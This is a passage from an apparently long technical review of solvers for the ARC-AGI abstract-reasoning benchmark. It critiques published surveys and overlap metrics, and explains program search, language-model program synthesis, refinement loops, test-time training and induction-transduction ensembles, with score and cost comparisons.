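
They also say that scores improved more in six months of 2024 than in the previous five years, which is true only if we include o3, the OpenAI model that scored 87.5% in December 2024 with far more computing power than any contest entry could use. The best competition score rose by 22.5 points that year, from 33% to 55.5%, which is less than the 33 points gained before 2024.

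Some other details conflict:

- The survey dates ARC-AGI-2 to 2024 in some places and January 2025 in another. It came out in March 2025.
- It attributes the 2025 entry by MindsAI to a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but says elsewhere that the contest entries had between 660 million and 8 billion.
- It describes *H-ARC*, the large study of human performance, as more than 1,700 solution attempts by 316 people. LeGris and colleagues recruited 1,729 people.
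- The best scores on the first two versions are 93.0% and 68.8% in the abstract, 96.0% and 84.6% in a summary of findings, and 90.5% and 54.2% in the conclusion.

The last of these suggests that the authors updated some passages as new results came in but not others. They call the survey the first release of a "living survey" and promise updates on a website. The March text, now out of date, describes interactive learning as unsolved, with a best score of about 13% on the preview of ARC-AGI-3, and gives 24% as the best contest result on ARC-AGI-2. The survey's main claim, that all kinds of solver lose a similar share of their score on ARC-AGI-2, rests on the same mixture of sources.

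### Zinkevich's review

Zinkevich followed PRISMA, a standard for systematic reviews that is common in medicine. It requires authors to report how many publications they found and why they excluded any. Zinkevich searched the preprint server arXiv, Google Scholar, two other databases and a supervisor's reading list for work in English or German from January 2024 onward. The search ended in May 2025, so the review barely covers ARC-AGI-2.

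The search found 538 manuscripts, or 494 without duplicates. Screening reduced these to 88, and reading them in full eliminated 36. After additions from other sources, the paper's body and conclusion give a total of 62, although the abstract gives 65. Zinkevich did all this alone and rates the resulting risk of bias as high. The review does share its underlying data, so other people can check the decisions.

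Each publication has a short summary and a set of tags, such as "induction", "transduction" or "test-time training". Zinkevich turned these into a knowledge graph, a network that links each summary to its tags. Selecting a tag highlights everything connected to it, so a reader can see how often two techniques occur together. Of 13 approaches that used a domain-specific language (a small programming language made for grid puzzles), ten used it to synthesise programs and eight were tagged "induction".

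Zinkevich concludes from this that most approaches combine such a language with program synthesis and are therefore inductive. The counts do not support this conclusion, since 13 out of 62 is about a fifth, and more publications in the review were tagged as transduction than as induction.

### Measuring overlap between solvers

The more original part of the review asks whether different solvers succeed on the same puzzles. It uses the Szymkiewicz–Simpson coefficient. If A and B are the sets of puzzles that two solvers get right, then

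overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ min(|A|, |B|)

where |A ∩ B| is the number both solve and min(|A|, |B|) is the number the weaker one solves. Suppose one solver gets 50 puzzles right, another gets 30, and they have 24 in common. The coefficient is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. Together they solve 50 + 30 − 24 = 56 puzzles.

The coefficient is the share of the weaker solver's puzzles that the stronger one also solved. A coefficient of 1 means that the stronger solver solved all of them, so combining the two gains nothing. Zinkevich reverses the definition, describing the coefficient as the share of the stronger solver's puzzles that the weaker one also solved. In the example, that share would be 24 ÷ 50, or 0.48.

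The coefficient depends partly on how well each solver performs, although the review calls it independent of performance. If the two solvers in the example faced 100 puzzles and their successes were unrelated, the stronger one would solve about half of the weaker one's 30 puzzles, giving a coefficient of 0.5. If the stronger solver got 90 puzzles right, the coefficient would be about 0.9. A high value is therefore weak evidence that the solvers are similar when one of them is very good. Zinkevich recognises this problem for o3, which solved almost 90% of the puzzles and overlapped almost completely with every other solver.

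The second measure, the gain coefficient, counts how many puzzles one solver adds to another. The review prints it as |A ∩ B| − |A|, which can never be positive. The description calls for a union instead:

gain(A, B) = |A ∪ B| − |A|

In the example, adding the weaker solver to the stronger one gains 56 − 50 = 6 puzzles, while adding the stronger to the weaker gains 56 − 30 = 26. A large gain can therefore mean that the solvers have complementary strengths or just that the added one is much better. Adding o3 to Gemini 1.5 gains 355 puzzles, mostly because Gemini 1.5 solved so few.

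Zinkevich took both measures from *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024), which compared DreamCoder, a system that learns to write programs, with the language model GPT-4. The two had similar accuracy on a set of easier puzzles but an overlap of only 37%. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggested that combining the two systems could almost double performance. By their own formula, however, the combination would improve on the better solver by at most 63%, and only if it always picked the right answer.

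ARC allows two attempts per puzzle, so a team with two solvers can submit one answer from each and get every puzzle that either one solves on its first try. With three or more solvers, the team needs some way to choose between answers.

All 16 solvers in Zinkevich's overlap analysis come from one paper, *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) by Drori and colleagues, which had results for individual puzzles. Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet had little overlap in the puzzles they solved, while either DeepSeek-R1 or o1 at its highest setting could solve every puzzle the other could. For nearly every general language model, BARC and MARC, two systems built specifically for ARC, solved some puzzles that the model missed. These results support the finding in *ARC Prize 2024* that different methods solve different puzzles, but the solvers are now old, and the strongest current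 models leave few ARC-AGI-1 puzzles unsolved.

The same data contradict the claim in the review's abstract that no AI system had surpassed average human performance. Zinkevich says the analysis used the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. People averaged about 76% on those puzzles with three attempts, and o3 solved almost 90%.

### How the official reports differ

The ARC Prize technical reports avoid many of these problems because contest entries run on the same hidden puzzles under the same limits. In the report on 2025, Chollet and colleagues accept only scores on the semi-private or private puzzle sets as evidence of a new record.

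The reports also contain some comparisons between versions of the same system. Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 with and without software from the company Poetiq that checks and revises the model's answers. With the software, the score rose from 31% to 54%, though the cost rose far more. Because both tests used the same model, they are better evidence about the value of revising answers than any average across different systems.

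But the reports mostly cover successful work. From 1,455 teams and 90 papers, the 2025 report discusses the top five contest entries, the prize-winning papers and a few honourable mentions, along with several commercial systems. A reader can learn which methods won, but not how many teams tried the same methods and failed. The surveys also include weak results, such as an inductive solver that scored 15.1%, so they better show how much results can vary within one approach.

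Chollet and colleagues also use a very broad category, the refinement loop, which they call the defining theme of 2025. In a refinement loop, a solver proposes something, checks it against feedback and revises it. The term covers test-time training, evolving programs, the Tiny Recursive Model and long chains of reasoning in commercial models. Because the category includes nearly all the leading systems, it cannot explain why some of them did better than others.

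The official report also includes some scores that are not from the hidden set. The 20% it gives for CompressARC, a prize-winning small network, is from the public evaluation set. The report also says that SOAR, a system that trains a language model on its own attempts to write programs, improved performance "by up to 52%". In their survey, Vahdati and colleagues correctly give 52% as the share of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that SOAR solved.

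## Solvers that search for a program

Until 2023, the leading ARC solvers used explicit induction. Their developers wrote a library of grid operations, such as mirroring a grid or cropping it to one object, and the solver tried combinations of these operations until one reproduced every example. The 2020 Kaggle winner, icecuber, used this method. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes that year's other top entries similarly and notes that some developers used fast low-level code to try more combinations.

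### Searching through hand-written operations

The solver first applies each operation to the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs. If no single operation works, it applies every operation again to each of the results, which tests all two-step programs, and then moves on to longer ones. Once a program reproduces all the example outputs, the solver runs it on the test input.

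In the invented puzzle from earlier, coloured cells slide to the right. A solver whose library includes "mirror each row" and "slide everything left", but has no operation for sliding right, can still solve it by mirroring, sliding left and mirroring again. The top row of the test grid, 6 7 0, becomes 0 7 6, then 7 6 0, and finally 0 6 7, which is correct.

Program search is difficult because the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 20 operations, each added step multiplies the number by 20, so there are 400 two-step programs, 3.2 million five-step programs and 64 million six-step programs. In seven minutes, roughly the time per puzzle in the 2024 contest, a solver that tested 10,000 programs a second could test every program of up to five steps but only about 1% of those with six. Dropping duplicates saves some work, since mirroring a grid twice restores the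 original, but every extra step still makes the search many times longer.

Developers can shorten the programs by adding operations to the library. If they add "slide right", the invented puzzle takes one step instead of three. But doubling the library from 20 operations to 40 raises the number of three-step programs from 8,000 to 64,000, so puzzles that still need three steps take eight times as long. Each new operation also puts more of the developer's knowledge into the solver, which would count as priors in Chollet's formula. If a puzzle needs an operation that isn't in the library and can't be built from the others, more computing power won't help.

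icecuber's scores suggest that this last problem was serious. The solver did about twice as well on the public puzzles as on the private ones, and Li, Jayakumar and Dionisopoulos take the gap as a sign that hand-written libraries generalise poorly. That is plausible, because developers can look at the public puzzles and write operations to suit them. But the public puzzles were also easier, so the gap probably overstates the problem.

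Li and colleagues built a solver that describes the objects in a grid as lists of numbers and uses them to estimate which operations are likely to help. It then uses the standard A* algorithm to extend the most promising partial programs first. It solved only 4 of 400 public puzzles, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning good descriptions of the objects.

### Language models that write programs

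Large language models made a much better guide, because they had already learned from a great deal of human code. In June 2024 Greenblatt, in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), described a solver with no library of grid operations at all. It worked on each puzzle as follows:

1. The solver gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the puzzle as images and as text. For many puzzles the text also listed the connected shapes and the cells that change between input and output.
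2. The model reasoned about the rule in words and then wrote a Python program for it. The solver repeated this about 5,000 times.
3. The solver ran every program on the example inputs and compared the results with the correct outputs.
4. It chose 12 programs that came close and showed the model where their outputs were wrong. The model wrote about 3,000 revised programs.
5. The solver took a majority vote among the programs that reproduced all the examples.

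Suppose that in the sliding puzzle the model starts with the program that mirrors each row. The solver would give the model the faulty row from the second example, 0 4 0, next to the correct row, 0 0 4. The model would then have a good chance of inferring that the cells slide to the edge.

Generating so many programs helps because each one is another chance to get a correct program. If the model writes a correct program with probability p, the chance of getting at least one in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 5,000 tries, that chance is more than 99% when p is one in a thousand, but only about 5% when p is one in 100,000. Harder puzzles have a smaller p, so each doubling of n solves a few more of them. Greenblatt measured a gain of about 3 percentage points per doubling.

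The solver scored 50% on 100 randomly chosen puzzles from the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 with three attempts per puzzle, and 48% with two. Without revision it scored 37%, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% by sampling alone would have taken about 100,000 programs per puzzle. Better prompts also greatly reduced the computing needed, since the simplest prompt would have required about 43,000 programs to reach 37%.

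Greenblatt spent about six days on the project. He thought many of the remaining failures had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o could not read the colours in images of grids larger than about 12×12, and its programs were often off by one cell. He estimated the method would need about 2 million programs per puzzle to reach 70%.

The post's title calls the result state of the art, but commenters pointed out that this was doubtful. The earlier record of 34% was set on the private puzzles, and the solver that set it had scored 52% on the public ones. Greenblatt agreed that he would not have made the claim had he known this.

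ARC Prize reported that a later test on the semi-private puzzles, using 2,048 programs per puzzle, gave 43%. The smaller number of programs is enough to explain the drop. Going from about 8,000 programs to 2,048 halves the number twice, and at 3 points per halving, the two-attempt score would fall from 48% to 42%. The drop need not mean that GPT-4o had seen the public puzzles in training, as some commenters had worried.

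### Was the model learning anything?

Greenblatt also used the result to argue against Chollet, who had said that language models fail at ARC because they cannot learn anything new after training. Greenblatt argued that if solving half the puzzles takes at least a little learning on each one, then something in the solver must be learning. In his view, picking the best of several thousand programs hardly counts as learning, because none of them would work if they were random Python code. He concluded that the model must have learned something about each rule from the examples in its prompt.

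A commenter under the post quoted Chollet's reply that generating many programs and testing each one is program synthesis, an established method he had recommended himself. Its main obstacle is "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth that limited the operation search. Chollet thought that a neural network could point the search to the right area, while exact checks would catch the network's mistakes.

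Both men accept that the model narrows the search enormously and that it needs the checks. They disagree about whether this narrowing should be called learning. The scores cannot settle that question, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that language models contribute only memorised answers, because the solver did nearly as well on puzzles that were not online.

### Evolving code, then English

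Greenblatt's solver revised its programs once. Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), turned revision into an evolutionary search. His solver scores each Python program on the examples, keeps the best ones as "parents", asks the model to write improved versions, and repeats the process. It reached 53.6% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024.

Berman's solver scored about ten points higher than Greenblatt's. It is hard to know how much of the gain came from evolution, because Berman also used a different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

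For ARC-AGI-2, Berman switched from Python to English. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes his 2025 solver, in which the model writes instructions that a person could follow. The solver generates up to 40 sets of instructions per puzzle, using 36 prompts that change as the search goes on. It scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles.

Some rules are easier to express in English than in code. "Fit each shape into the hole that matches it" is one short sentence, but a Python program for it has to define a shape, a hole and a match, and handle every awkward case. However, a computer cannot run an English sentence directly, so a language model has to carry out the instructions on each example, and it may make mistakes. If the output is wrong, either the instructions or the model could have caused the error, and the solver cannot determine which.

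Other developers kept to code for this reason. In *Solution Summary*, Guillermo Barbadillo (ironbar) preferred code because a solver can verify it on the examples and improve it by comparing its output with the correct grid.

### Reusing earlier work

Greenblatt's solver started from scratch on each puzzle. Eric Pang's 2025 solver also evolves Python programs, but it adds useful ones to a library that guides what the model writes next. The library resembles icecuber's list of operations, except that the solver writes the operations itself.

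Pang's solver scored 26.0% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the run cost $476, compared with $3,648 for Berman's English version. The scores differ by only about four puzzles out of 120, which could easily be chance, but Berman's run cost nearly eight times as much. A test with the library switched off would be needed to show how much of the saving came from reuse.

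SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), runs an evolutionary search for programs, trains its language model further on the record of that search, and searches again with the improved model. It solved up to 52% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize (2025) emphasises that SOAR used open models, without hand-written operations or a collection of human solutions to learn from.

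Failed programs can also supply training data. Barbadillo's work for the 2025 contest used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at a different task. For example, a program that mirrors each row fails the sliding puzzle, but it correctly solves a puzzle with the same inputs and mirrored outputs. A solver can therefore make a correct training example from almost any program that runs. Barbadillo proposed doing this during the test, so that the model could adjust to each new puzzle as it searched.

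### Refinement around commercial models

By late 2025, commercial models could solve many puzzles without outside software, and developers began building refinement loops around these models. In ARC Prize's tests, Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

Some of the gain might have come from spending more. A fairer comparison would give the unassisted model the same $31 per puzzle to make independent attempts and vote on the answer. Greenblatt's results suggest that revision would still score higher, since 3,000 revisions improved his solver as much as tens of thousands of new programs did, but his solver used a much weaker model.

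Poetiq reports that the same software brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score at about $60 per puzzle, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. According to ARC Prize, refinement loops work only if the model already knows enough about the subject and the task provides a feedback signal. ARC puzzles provide an unusually good signal because each one comes with solved examples, which many real tasks lack.

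### Choosing between programs that fit

The examples cannot settle every case. In the sliding puzzle, for instance, the painting program fits them just as well as the sliding program.

Solvers commonly prefer the shortest program, on the assumption that a simple rule is more likely to be the intended one. But a program's length depends on the programming language. The sliding program is a single step if the library has an operation for sliding right, and the painting program is just as short if the library has one for painting the end of a row. Whoever writes the library therefore influences which rules count as simple.

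Greenblatt's solver uses a vote instead. If 60 of the programs that fit the examples slide the cells and the other 40 paint them, the solver submits the sliding answer as its first attempt and the painting answer as its second. Programs with different code count towards the same answer if they produce the same test grid, so the vote favours rules that the model finds in many ways. When too few programs fit all the examples to supply three different answers, the solver also counts programs that come close, giving more weight to the closest.

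Voting works badly when the model tends to misread a puzzle the same way each time. Land argues that this usually happens on the hardest puzzles, because if the most common answer were right, the best models would already be solving them. He therefore designed his ensemble of three commercial models to produce varied answers and then judge them on their reasoning.

For each puzzle, Land's solver collects up to 29 candidate answers from models that work with text, look at images, or write and run code. If several early candidates agree, the solver skips the remaining, more expensive ones. Three judges, also language models, then read all the candidates' reasoning together. Each judge gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, and can also combine parts of the candidates into a new answer. The solver submits the two answers with the most points as its two attempts.

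This solver scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 at $38.99 per puzzle, while the best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. On the public puzzles it scored 76.1% at $19.69. On ARC-AGI-1, where early agreement is more common, the cost fell to $11.40.

Land reports that the judges solved seven more cases on the public set than a majority vote would have, for about 13% of the total cost. This is good value, but seven cases out of 120 puzzles add at most about six percentage points, so a majority vote over the same candidates would still have scored around 70%. Most of the solver's lead over single models probably came from pooling many answers from three strong models.

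Judges also cannot help if every candidate gets the rule wrong. In one puzzle Land describes, shapes like spaceships contain coloured particles near the exhaust. The rule is to remove the particles and line them up in front of each ship's nose. All 29 candidates got this wrong.

Greenblatt found revision essential, while Land found that repeated refinement made the candidates more alike and lowered the score. Both could be right about their own solvers. Greenblatt's model, GPT-4o, often had roughly the right idea but made a small coding error, which feedback can fix. The models in Land's solver already check their own reasoning at length, so their remaining errors are more often wrong ideas about the rule. Asking for a revision may then keep the model on its first idea when a fresh start would be more useful. Poetiq's results complicate this explanation, since its loop greatly improved Gemini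 3 Pro, a model of the same generation as those in Land's solver. The value of revision seems to depend on whether feedback can lead the model to a new rule or only to a neater version of the old one, which none of these tests measured directly.

The table shows the main results. ARC Prize's community list seems to give the total cost of each run, so the costs per puzzle for Berman and Pang are that total divided by the number of semi-private puzzles. The list also gives $40,000 for Greenblatt's run, which may be wrong because the leaderboard's rules limited spending on commercial models to $10,000.

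| Solver | Year | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 43.0% | unclear |
| Berman, Python | 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 53.6% | about $29 |
| SOAR | 2025 | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 52% | – |
| Pang | 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 26.0% | about $4 |
| Berman, English | 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 29.4% | about $30 |
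| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| Land | 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Berman's English solver, Poetiq's solver and Land's solver each cost between $30 and $39 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, but their scores range from 29.4% to 72.9%. They appeared within about five months of each other, and each used newer models than the one before. Better models probably explain much of the rise, but the solvers' designs differ too much to isolate the models' contribution.

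The same community list includes a 2026 solver by the company Noemon that combines refinement, voting and a judge. Noemon measured its score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 using the public training puzzles, which are easier, so the score does not establish an advance on Land's result. The list also includes agents that write programs to model the games of ARC-AGI-3.

### AlexNot, a solver without a neural network

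Case and Danger took the opposite approach in 2026 with AlexNot, a solver that has no neural network. This makes it closer to icecuber's solver than to any of the systems in the table. It solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost about $0.000035, so the whole set cost less than half a cent.

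AlexNot treats understanding a puzzle as compressing it. It penalizes each program for the errors it makes on the examples and for its complexity. A program that just stores the example outputs makes no errors, but it is about as long as the data, so it scores poorly. A short program that reproduces the same outputs scores much better. AlexNot improves its programs by evolution, as Berman's solver does, but it uses hand-written pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge, rather than a language model, to suggest where to search.

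The search keeps many programs and ranks their answers by probability, so the second-ranked answer can serve as a second attempt. People can also read every program it produces. To show that the method works beyond coloured grids, Case and Danger adapted it to find differential equations in noisy measurements from physics, the life sciences and business. The adapted method rediscovered known equations.

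Case and Danger compare AlexNot's score with the top three private scores of 2025. Chollet and colleagues list MindsAI third, at 12.64%. The winner, NVARC, did nearly twice as well as AlexNot but cost more than 5,000 times as much per puzzle. The comparison slightly favors AlexNot, because its developers could study the puzzles it was scored on. The result is still striking for a solver of this type, because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had deliberately removed puzzles that the 2020 searches could solve. Symbolic search could evidently still solve some of the new puzzles.

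Case and Danger scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard by combining AlexNot with NVARC, which trains a neural network on each test puzzle. AlexNot added only about 2.6 points to NVARC's average score, or roughly three puzzles.

That is less than we would expect if the two solvers' successes were independent. Suppose AlexNot can solve 13.33% of the hidden puzzles, as it did of the public ones. Under independence, NVARC would miss about 71% of the puzzles AlexNot solves, so the combination would gain about 9.5 points and score over 38%. The actual gain suggests that NVARC misses only about a fifth of the puzzles AlexNot solves, and that both solvers mostly succeed on the same easier ones.

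The true share could be higher. AlexNot may have done worse on the hidden puzzles than on the public ones, and each answer it supplied may have replaced a correct second attempt by NVARC. A gain this small could also be partly chance. The code for both systems is open, so anyone could run them separately on the 120 public puzzles and count the ones only AlexNot solves.

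## Solvers that train on the test puzzle

NVARC, the 2025 winner, relies on test-time training, as did the winners of the 2023 and 2024 contests. The method breaks no rules, because the solver trains only on the puzzle's example pairs and never sees the test output.

An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it has to work out a new rule from the examples in its prompt. Test-time training also changes the weights temporarily for a single puzzle.

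### The method on one puzzle

Suppose the sliding puzzle from earlier had a third example pair, with two coloured cells in the top row:

```
Example 3

5 0 1      0 5 1
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0
0 2 0      0 0 2
```

A typical solver would go through these steps:

1. Before the contest, the team trains an open language model on many ARC-like puzzles, so that it can already read grids and examples.
2. The solver hides the output of one example pair and treats that pair as a test. Doing this with each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers, each with two examples left to learn from.
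3. It rotates and reflects each practice puzzle to get eight versions, counting the original, which makes 24. Changing the order of the two remaining examples doubles this to 48, and swapping colours gives many more.
4. The model predicts the hidden outputs, and a standard training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct grids more probable.
5. The updated model predicts the real test output in all eight orientations, and the solver turns each prediction back.
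6. The solver submits the two grids that appear most often, then restores the original weights for the next puzzle.

The fourth step can correct a wrong guess about the rule. A model that had learned to paint the last cell of each row would predict 0 0 1 or 0 0 5 for the top row of Example 3. The correct row is 0 5 1, so the update makes sliding more probable.

In a copy turned clockwise, the cells slide down instead of right. That is a different rule, but all the grids in the copy follow it, so the copy is still a fair puzzle. For the test input from earlier, the fifth step looks like this:

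```
Test, turned clockwise     Prediction     Turned back

0 0 6                      0 0 0          0 6 7
8 0 7               ->     0 0 6     ->   0 0 0
0 0 0                      8 0 7          0 0 8
```

If five orientations produce this grid, two produce the painting answer and one produces a stray error, the solver submits the sliding answer first and the painting answer second. Cole and Osman of MindsAI explain in *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* that voting helps because a puzzle has many wrong answers and only one right one. Wrong predictions therefore tend to differ from one another, while correct ones match.

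### How much each part adds

MindsAI won the 2023 ARCathon with an early version of this method. Its solver used LongT5, an open language model from Google, to predict output grids directly. The team also tried having the model write programs, but that did worse in early trials.

Four teams measured their systems with and without the two main parts, test-time training and prediction from several augmented views:

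| System | Puzzles | Neither | Augmented prediction only | Test-time training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | ARC-AGI-1, private | 5% | 13% | – | 39% |
| Akyürek and colleagues | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 18.3% | – | – | 47.1% |
| Li and colleagues, transduction | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 29.1% | 35.3% | 39.3% | 43.0% |
| The ARChitects, 2024 method | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 18.3% | – | 44.5% | 62.5% |

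The second row comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024), the third from *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), and the last from *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025).

The models and training data differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Test-time training brought large gains in every system where its effect was measured separately. Only Li and colleagues tested all four combinations of test-time training and augmented prediction. Augmented prediction alone added about 6 points and training alone about 10, but together they added 14, so they fix some of the same mistakes.

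MindsAI's gains look even larger in the team's abstract, which gives them as 260% and 300%, meaning that the score became 2.6 times and then 3 times as high. The paper also claims 58% on the private set for a later version, while the official 2024 result was 55.5%.

A larger LongT5 model, which had seen only about a tenth of the training puzzles, scored 10% with neither part, twice the score of the fully trained smaller model. With both parts, the larger model scored 26% and the smaller one 39%. Cole and Osman conclude that practice on ARC puzzles beforehand makes a model better at learning during the test. That is plausible, but each run was limited to two hours on one GPU, and a larger model gets less training done in that time. They doubt that the time limit explains the whole gap.

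### Which details matter

Akyürek and colleagues took their method apart using a small model and 80 public puzzles, 20 from each of four difficulty levels. Most of the parts made a clear difference:

| Version of the method | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the outputs of the remaining examples | 26 |
| One set of weight changes shared by all puzzles | 22 |
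| Training on single pairs instead of practice puzzles | 18 |
| No augmentation during training | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

(The paper writes some of these numbers as percentages, but the losses it reports only add up if they are counts.)

Training on single pairs teaches the model to turn one input into one output, while training on practice puzzles teaches it to do so given other examples, as the real test requires. The result for shared weight changes also makes sense, since ARC puzzles all look alike and training on one rule can interfere with another.

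Most teams train only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. This saves memory and makes it easy to start over on each puzzle. MindsAI instead updated every weight.

More practice on each puzzle also helps. In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) tested VARC, a network that treats grids as images, with about 15,000 and about 300,000 practice presentations for a puzzle with three examples. The larger number raised the score in every comparison, with a median gain of 6.1 points, but it also raised the computing time for 400 puzzles from 12–18 GPU-hours to more than 190. Using 1,001 augmented versions instead of 51 did not reliably help when the total amount of practice stayed the same. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

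The method has some use outside ARC. Akyürek and colleagues tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly language-based tasks, with ten examples per task. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, although the team could not rotate or recolour the examples. The gains were largest on tasks with a regular structure, such as matching brackets. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, a task that takes step-by-step calculation.

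### The ARChitects' search and scoring

The ARChitects won in 2024 with a better way of finding candidate answers and choosing between them. Their 8-billion-parameter model writes a grid one cell at a time. A simple decoder picks the most probable digit for each cell, so one early mistake can spoil the whole grid.

The ARChitects used depth-first search instead. Their solver multiplies the probabilities of the digits written so far and drops any partial grid whose product falls below a threshold, usually 9%. When it finishes or drops a grid, it goes back to the last cell where another digit was still possible.

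In the sliding puzzle, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a 0 in the first cell of the test output. For the second cell, it assigns 0.70 to a 6, 0.25 to a 0 and 0.05 to a 7. The partial row 0 6 has a probability of 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67, and 0 0 has 0.24, so the search follows both. It drops 0 7, which has 0.05, without generating the rest of the grid.

A grid's probability is a product of probabilities, so it never rises as the grid gets longer. The search can therefore discard any partial grid below the threshold and still find every answer above it. At most 11 complete answers can each have a probability above 9%, so the list stays short.

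The solver runs this search on 16 augmented versions of the puzzle and pools the results. It then scores every candidate with the same model on 16 new versions:

score(s) = P(φ₁(s) | φ₁(p)) × P(φ₂(s) | φ₂(p)) × … × P(φ₁₆(s) | φ₁₆(p))

Here p is the puzzle, s is the candidate grid, φ₁ to φ₁₆ are the augmentations, and P is the probability the model assigns to the candidate given the augmented puzzle. The two highest-scoring candidates become the two attempts.

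Multiplying the probabilities penalises a candidate that has a low probability in even one view. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.4 in each of four views, while another has 0.9 in three and 0.01 in the fourth. The second has the higher average (0.68 against 0.40), but the solver ranks the first higher because its product is 0.026, against 0.007 for the second.

Franzen and colleagues back this up with a theorem. Let Q be the distribution that comes from multiplying the m views' probabilities, taking the m-th root and rescaling by a constant Z so that the total is 1. With KL as the usual measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one,

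KL(truth, Q) = average of KL(truth, view j) + log Z

and log Z is never positive. The combined distribution is therefore at least as close to the truth as the views are on average, and it gains most when they disagree. But a plain average of the probabilities has the same guarantee, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer multiplication. The experiments do. With the same candidates, multiplying solved 71.6% of the public evaluation puzzles and averaging solved 66.6%.

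The correct grid was among the candidates for 76.0% of the puzzles, so the scoring step rarely failed to select it. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% raised this share to 83.5%, but the final score rose only to 71.8%, and the run took more than six times as long. At that threshold, the model's ranking of candidates limited the score more than the search did.

The whole method cost about two cents per puzzle. Other teams have adopted the scoring idea. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, for example, describes a solver that also combines likelihoods across augmented views.

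The two best scores of 2024 came from the system that Franzen and colleagues describe and from MindsAI's solver. Both systems predicted grids directly, and the first never searches for a program. Their scores are therefore poor support for the claim in *ARC Prize 2024* that only combinations of induction and transduction could compete for the top scores.

### Do induction and transduction solve different puzzles?

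The best evidence that the two approaches complement each other comes from BARC, a system by Li and colleagues. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write Python programs and another to predict grids. Both copies learned from the same synthetic puzzles, so neither the network nor the training puzzles could explain a difference between them.

In the first experiments, one model missed most of the puzzles the other solved. Two networks can differ by luck, so Li and colleagues retrained them many times from different random starting points. Models of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, unlike models of different kinds.

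On ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles sorted by concept, programs were better at counting, while direct prediction was better at judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. Programs are also good at combining several exact steps, which ConceptARC rarely requires.

To combine the two, BARC samples up to 20,000 programs and uses the output of one that reproduces every example. If none does, it uses the predicted grid. About 9% of the programs that fit the examples still gave the wrong test output.

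On the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the final induction model scored 38%, the transduction model scored 43%, and the two combined scored 56.75%. If the two models' successes were unrelated, a perfect combination would have scored about 65%. The models complement each other, but they also solve many of the same easier puzzles.

Better test-time training narrows the difference between grid-predicting and program-writing models. BARC's grid-predicting model originally solved 42.2% of the puzzles that its program-writing model solved. When Akyürek and colleagues applied their own training and voting to the same grid-predicting model, the share rose to 73.5%. Some of this increase was inevitable because the model's overall score also rose, to 53%. But the result shows that many puzzles that seemed to need a program can be solved without one.

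Adding BARC's programs to this improved model still raised the score from 53% to about 62% (Akyürek and colleagues report both 61.9% and 62.8%). The combination scored 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles.

Induction also needs more computing than the contest allowed, which was one cheap GPU and a few minutes per puzzle. Li and colleagues entered a reduced version of BARC that sampled only a few hundred programs and did no test-time training. On the private puzzles, induction alone scored 4% and transduction alone scored 18%. Combining them raised the score only to 19%.

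### Making synthetic puzzles

The official training set of ARC-AGI-1 is small, so most teams make more puzzles. The simplest way is to generate new grids for existing rules. RE-ARC, by Michael Hodel, who was a member of MindsAI, has a program for each of the 400 training puzzles that can produce any number of new examples of the same rule.

Li and colleagues also wanted new rules. They began with 160 "seeds", which are hand-written programs for training puzzles. Each seed has a description in English, a function that carries out the rule, and another function that generates suitable input grids. From these they made new puzzles in three steps:

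1. A language model reads several descriptions and writes a new one that changes or combines their ideas.
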